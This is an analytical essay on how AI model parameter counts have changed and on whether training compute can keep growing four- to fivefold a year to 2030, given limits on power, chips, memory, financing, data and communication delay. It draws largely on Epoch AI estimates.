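In April 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster processor clock speeds, which chipmakers eventually abandoned. Much of the evidence since then supports him. According to Scientific American, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. That is a 142-fold reduction, or a halving about every three and a half months. Some of the reduction may come from small models training on text that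 resembles the test, but probably not all of it.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without adding any parameters. Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October 2026 and trained it for three more weeks before releasing its weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41% in that time, a gain that can't be due to size. Kimi K3, with more than two and a half times as many parameters, scored 21%. However, that comparison comes from Mistral's own chart and covers a single test, and K3 did very well on others when it came out.

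Broader measures show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Erdil estimates that leading models were much smaller than GPT-4 at the time.

Li replies that a model can learn a better method of reasoning that takes up fewer parameters, but it still has to store facts such as the founding year of an obscure museum. He tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If knowledge per parameter had doubled every 3.5 months, as one study found for general capability, scores at a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. They rose by 1.6 points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Letting a model reason before answering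 added only 2.3 points on average.

This is good evidence that adding parameters still increases a model's knowledge, though Li chose questions that no one could answer by reasoning. It is less clear how useful that knowledge is, since a smaller model with a search engine can look up many of the same facts.

The other reply is that companies stopped enlarging their models only for a while. Transformer attributes the pause to a temporary shortage of chips and to cheaper gains from post-training. Several developers have since returned to larger models. Moonshot's largest model grew 2.7-fold in about a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 5.4 scored between 68% and 72% on Li's questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 83%, which he takes as a sign of a larger model. Erdil predicted that most of the next generation would exceed GPT-4's size. Li's central estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that prediction,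 but their ranges are too wide to confirm it.

Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-3 gives a rough check of how much model size has grown with compute. Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute. Starting from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, Kaplan's rule would have led to 38 trillion and Chinchilla's to 7 trillion. Musk's statement implies that Grok 4 has 3 trillion, and Li estimates 2 trillion, so size grew as about the 0.3 to 0.4 power of compute. Part of the shortfall is because GPT-3 was too large for the compute used to train it. Starting from Chinchilla instead gives an exponent between 0.50 and 0.56, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

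That calculation uses total parameters. If Grok 4 is as sparse as the open models in the table above, 3 trillion parameters would mean only 90 to 180 billion active ones, about the same as GPT-3 or fewer. Nearly all of the 1,600-fold increase in compute would then have gone into processing more tokens.

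## What limits further growth to 2030

Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2020. Whether this can continue to 2030 depends on supplies of electricity, chips, money and training data, and on how quickly huge numbers of chips can exchange results. These also limit the size of networks, because under Chinchilla's rule the optimal number of parameters rises with the square root of compute.

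Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, examined all of these except money in detail. It assessed whether fourfold growth a year was technically possible and left open whether anyone would pay for it. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

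### Turning a supply into a training run

The largest run that a stock of chips allows can be calculated as OpenAI did for AlexNet, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the lower precision that Epoch AI expected developers to adopt. At a third of their top speed, 20 million H100s would need 174 days for 2 × 10²⁹ operations. For the power limit, Epoch AI calculated how many chips the available electricity could run. For the data limit, it calculated the largest model that developers could train on the available data at 20 tokens per parameter. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain 10% to 40% of the power or chips.

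| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | Not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100 equivalent is any mix of chips with the computing power of one H100. The ranges are wide because each is the product of several uncertain figures. Epoch AI expected electrical power to run short first, then chips.

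A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030. It gave three credible reasons why they might not: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI, such as automating research. The last could also speed up growth.

### Power

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last 3 times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor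 of 24, so the run would need 27 MW × 5,000 / 24, or just under 6 gigawatts (GW). A large aluminium smelter uses about 1 GW.

A developer could spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, leaving 30 GW for AI after other uses. If the company with the largest share had a third of that and used 80% of it for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW.

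The 80% share of the company's power assumed for the training run looks too high. Epoch AI has since estimated that AI's power demand divides about equally between training, experiments and answering users. With a third of the company's power, the run would have 3.3 GW, enough for about 10²⁹ FLOP. This reduction amounts to less than one year's growth at the fourfold rate.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the largest AI supercomputers were growing. It collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

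| | Growth per year | Largest system, March 2025 | Trend in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (16-bit) | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |
| Chips | 1.6-fold | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | $7 billion | $200 billion |

At a third of its top speed, the 2030 system would perform 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations in 300 days, close to Epoch AI's figure. The two studies aren't fully independent, because several of the authors work at Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues also thought power would be the main constraint, since the system would need 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Their data cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so they may have missed some large systems.

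So far, power has kept up with the trend. Doubling every year from 300 MW would have brought the largest site to about 950 MW by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, excluding power for cooling. Epoch AI says about one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Its *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, slightly faster than the trend in Pilz and colleagues' data.

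The sites now under construction would not keep up that pace. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, but doubling every ten months would require about 3,600 MW by then. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has begun, and some of the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a bigger site could still open in 2028. Even if the record grew only as fast as these plans imply, doubling every 16 months, it would reach 6.7 GW by June 2030, which is enough for the 6-GW run.

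The main difficulty with power is the time it takes to connect. Electricity costs far less than the chips it runs. Epoch AI calculated that a developer who had to pay for new gas power stations, even with carbon capture, would spend only about 20% more than on the chips alone. This would rise to 40% by 2030, because a dollar's worth of chips will use more electricity. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but when Epoch AI wrote, new power plants in the US waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transformers could take two years to arrive, and transmission lines took about ten years to build.

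Companies can partly avoid these queues by renting from developers who already have a connection. Anthropic is renting 1,428 MW this way from five sites of 168 to 430 MW each, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). This gets capacity built quickly, but a training run that needs all of it must run across several sites.

### Chips and memory

When Epoch AI studied chip production in 2024, the shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Processor manufacturing had spare capacity, since the H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and that each new chip would be 44% faster than one from the year before. Together,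 these would increase the computing power of yearly production 1.9- to 2.9-fold each year.

The actual figure has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

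At that rate there would be plenty of chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will reach around 860 million by the end of 2029, and the 2030 run would need just over 2% of them. If sales grew only 50% a year, the total would be about 180 million and the run would need 11%. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. A company with the same share could still do the run under the slower growth, but it would need nearly all its chips.

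Memory could hold growth below that. In 2024 manufacturers had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026. Much of the growth in output came from switching factories away from ordinary computer memory, which leaves less of that memory for other buyers. One analyst firm expected output of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year until 2028. If it grows at that rate but memory per chip rises 20% a year, the number of chips can grow by only 21% a year.

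The chips for much larger training runs already exist. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Colossus 2, a site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July. At 8-bit precision and a third of their peak speed, that many H100s could perform 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations in 174 days, or 22 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run. So a shortage of chips at single sites can't explain why the record has stood since 2025. The owners have been using the chips for other work, and SpaceXAI rents some of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

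The record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and mid-2026. But Epoch AI's June projections show no site larger than Colossus 2 until October 2027, when a Google site should reach 2 million H100 equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. A training run started there immediately would reach 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP that summer. That is slightly more than the total projected for July 2028 if training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, but only 60% of the total if it grows fivefold.

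### When the leading companies run out of room

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that a slowdown is coming because a developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the total is small. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

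If the two companies have 20% of the world's AI compute and continue to quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples, their share will grow by a third each year. It would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, their compute couldn't grow faster than chip production allows. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, as new capacity has since 2024, the two would need every AI chip in the world by the middle of 2029.

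The newest figures suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are still gaining ground. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices, because the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also compete for chips, which would use up the room for growth sooner.

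Serving users also takes up chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described how Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April because the company had too little server capacity. A company in that position has to choose between serving customers now and training a larger model. But the extra demand also brings in money for more chips, so it isn't obvious whether it will slow or speed up model growth overall by 2030.

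Epoch AI claimed that the present growth in compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", but it did not predict that progress would stop. Even if spending on new chips stopped growing, the total number of chips would keep rising for years and newer ones would be faster. The 2024 analysis was about whether a single training run of a certain size is possible. Both could be right, because a company whose total compute grows more slowly can still put a larger share of it into one run.

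### Money

Judging by Anthropic's recent deals, a gigawatt of capacity costs around $45 billion for computing systems and data centres combined. Investors committed $34.5 billion for somewhat more than 1 GW of TPU systems, and lenders provided $15.2 billion for the five data centres, which total 1.43 GW, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has estimated up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. The 6 GW for the 2030 run would therefore cost at least $270 billion to build, unless prices fall.

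No AI developer has that much cash, but Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that they may not need it. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. It still found lenders for nearly the whole amount. For the chips, the arrangement works as follows:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors and buys the chips as they are delivered, in about 16 stages.
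2. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the lease payments.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, someone else can take over the lease, or the chips can be sold.
4. If that doesn't raise enough, Broadcom, which profits from selling the systems, makes up the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't back, which will be repaid last. Google gives similar support for the data centres. Broadcom and the investment firms involved present the chip deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 GW for AI companies by 2028.

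Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deals support this for the next year or two, since much of the money was raised before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. They are weaker evidence for 2030 because most lenders relied on Broadcom and Google to cover losses, and those companies can't guarantee ever larger sums without investors starting to worry about them too.

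The Information interviewed executives who run or finance cloud companies that rent out AI chips and concluded, contrary to Epoch AI, that capital was becoming the main bottleneck. Even the richest companies show signs of strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow to cover the difference, but they can't do so indefinitely.

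AI developers have high revenue, but their spending is also high. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about twice the $25 billion a year that its revenue had passed in February. Axios pointed out that winning customers doesn't automatically close such a gap, because each new customer also needs computing power.

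Epoch AI expected industry-wide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies have no more room to increase their share, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling this spending every year, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Investors would have good reason to spend that much only if AI could do a large part of the world's work. That work would be valuable enough, since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, but nobody knows whether AI will be able to do it by 2030.

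A single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 400 times the compute of Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, roughly the past rate for AI chips, the run would cost about $53 billion in mid-2030. That is close to OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. But if final runs still account for only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the full research compute budget would be about $530 billion. A company could save money by running fewer experiments, but it would then know less about how to use the large run well.

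### Data

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP should use a model with 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens of data. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of deduplicated text and that this would grow by half by 2030. The largest known training set in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens.

Developers who prefer smaller models because they are cheaper to run would need even more data. At 100 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would train a model with 18 trillion active parameters on 1,800 trillion tokens. The shift to smaller models therefore makes a data shortage more likely.

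Much of the web is also poor training material. Filtering for FineWeb, a well-known dataset, removed about 85% of the text. But a model can learn from the same text several times, and from images and video. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add over 400 trillion tokens, though estimates of the right number per image range from 2 to 290. It is unclear how much this data would help a model write or reason.

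This is why the data range in the first table is so wide. Its upper end assumes that a stock of 6,000 trillion tokens of text, images and video will double by 2030, and that developers will discard 80% as low quality and train on the rest ten times. That gives 24,000 trillion tokens, close to the 20,000 trillion in the table. A model trained once on only the best text would use a tiny fraction of that.

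Training on synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could remove the data limit but would take more compute. In an example from Epoch AI, a model reasons step by step and uses ten times as much compute per answer. Its answers are then about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute, so they can be used to train that larger model. Generating enough of them would take about as much compute as the training itself. Out of a total of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, half would be used to produce data, and the best size for the model would fall from 41 trillion parameters to 29 trillion.

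Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. A developer can let a model attempt each problem many times and keep only the correct attempts. Reinforcement learning works in a similar way. For AlphaGo Zero, an earlier example, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the network. In subjects without a reliable check, mistakes can enter the training data, and models that learn too much from other models' output can get worse. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range for these reasons.

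A shortage of data is unlikely to stop compute from growing, but it could easily weaken the link between compute and model size. A developer who has run out of good text can still use compute to generate and check answers, which requires no additional parameters.

### Communication delay

A network trains on its data in batches, adjusting its parameters after each one. Thousands of chips can share the work on one batch, but the next batch can't start until they finish. Within a batch, signals must pass through the network's layers in order. Adding chips doesn't shorten these waits, and larger batches help only up to a certain size, beyond which the model learns less from each token.

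Epoch AI estimated that each layer takes at least 120 microseconds to process a batch, and assumed batches of 60 million tokens. Under those assumptions, the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 14,000 trillion tokens, or 233 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 850 layers. Training would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times as much as the 2030 run. With slower connections between groups of chips and different assumptions about batch size, the limit could be as low as 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

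Growth may become difficult earlier. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, another Epoch AI paper found that training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on current hardware because chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Such runs are still possible but need more chips or more time, which tightens the limits on power and money.

Spreading a run across the country adds a further delay. For data centres on an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, each exchange of results takes at least 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would still have time for 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The capacity of the cables is a tighter limit. With a single high-end network switch of 2024, sites training a 16-trillion-parameter model would need five seconds for every exchange, capping the run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected links with 80 to 400 times that capacity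 by 2030, and thought they would be cheap compared with the chips.

### Deliberate restraint

Companies can also decide to train less, or governments can require them to. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, amid calls for the whole industry to slow down.

A short pause makes little difference to a projection for 2030. If compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year and resumes that rate after the pause, losing a month lowers all later values by 11%, and losing a year lowers them by 75%. These figures may overstate the effect, since data centres under construction during a pause would be ready for use afterwards. A lasting cap on the size of training runs would matter much more than any temporary stop.

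The pauses also can't explain why the largest known run hasn't grown since Grok 4. That standstill began in 2025.

### Compute and size in 2030 at different growth rates

The following table extrapolates from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 over five years at four constant growth rates. It is not a forecast. The two faster rates, fourfold and fivefold a year, are the ends of the range that Epoch AI recommends as a baseline for expectations, before allowing for new bottlenecks. The two slower rates, twofold and about 2.2-fold a year, are half as steep on a logarithmic scale.

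The projection starts from Grok 4 at 2 trillion parameters, Li's estimate, which the 20-token rule also gives for the model's compute. Parameter count then grows with the square root of compute, so 1,024 times the compute gives 32 times the parameters. The power figures are scaled from Epoch AI's estimate of 6 GW for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Compute in July 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Parameters | Power needed |
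|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.70 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 3,125 times | 112 trillion | 47 GW |
| 4-fold | 0.60 | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 1,024 times | 64 trillion | 15 GW |
| 2.24-fold | 0.35 | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 56 times | 15 trillion | 0.8 GW |
| 2-fold | 0.30 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 32 times | 11 trillion | 0.5 GW |

At the slower rates, power would hardly limit growth, because the 2030 run would need no more than New Carlisle already has. Fivefold growth would need slightly more than 45 GW, the top of Epoch AI's range for linked sites. Fourfold growth falls within that range, but it would need several very large sites or one far larger than any now planned.

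The largest known training run is smaller than even the slowest growth rate in the table predicts. Doubling every year would have produced a run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, more than twice the size of the largest known run. Unless a larger run has been kept secret, growth from now on would have to be faster than the rates listed in the table to reach the table's values.

A network with 100 trillion parameters, Turchin's low estimate for the brain, would arrive in May 2030 at the fivefold rate, early in 2031 at the fourfold rate, and between 2035 and 2036 at the slower rates. If Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, as Musk's statement implies, these dates would be between six months and just over a year earlier. They would be later if developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning or keep models small so that answers stay cheap to produce.
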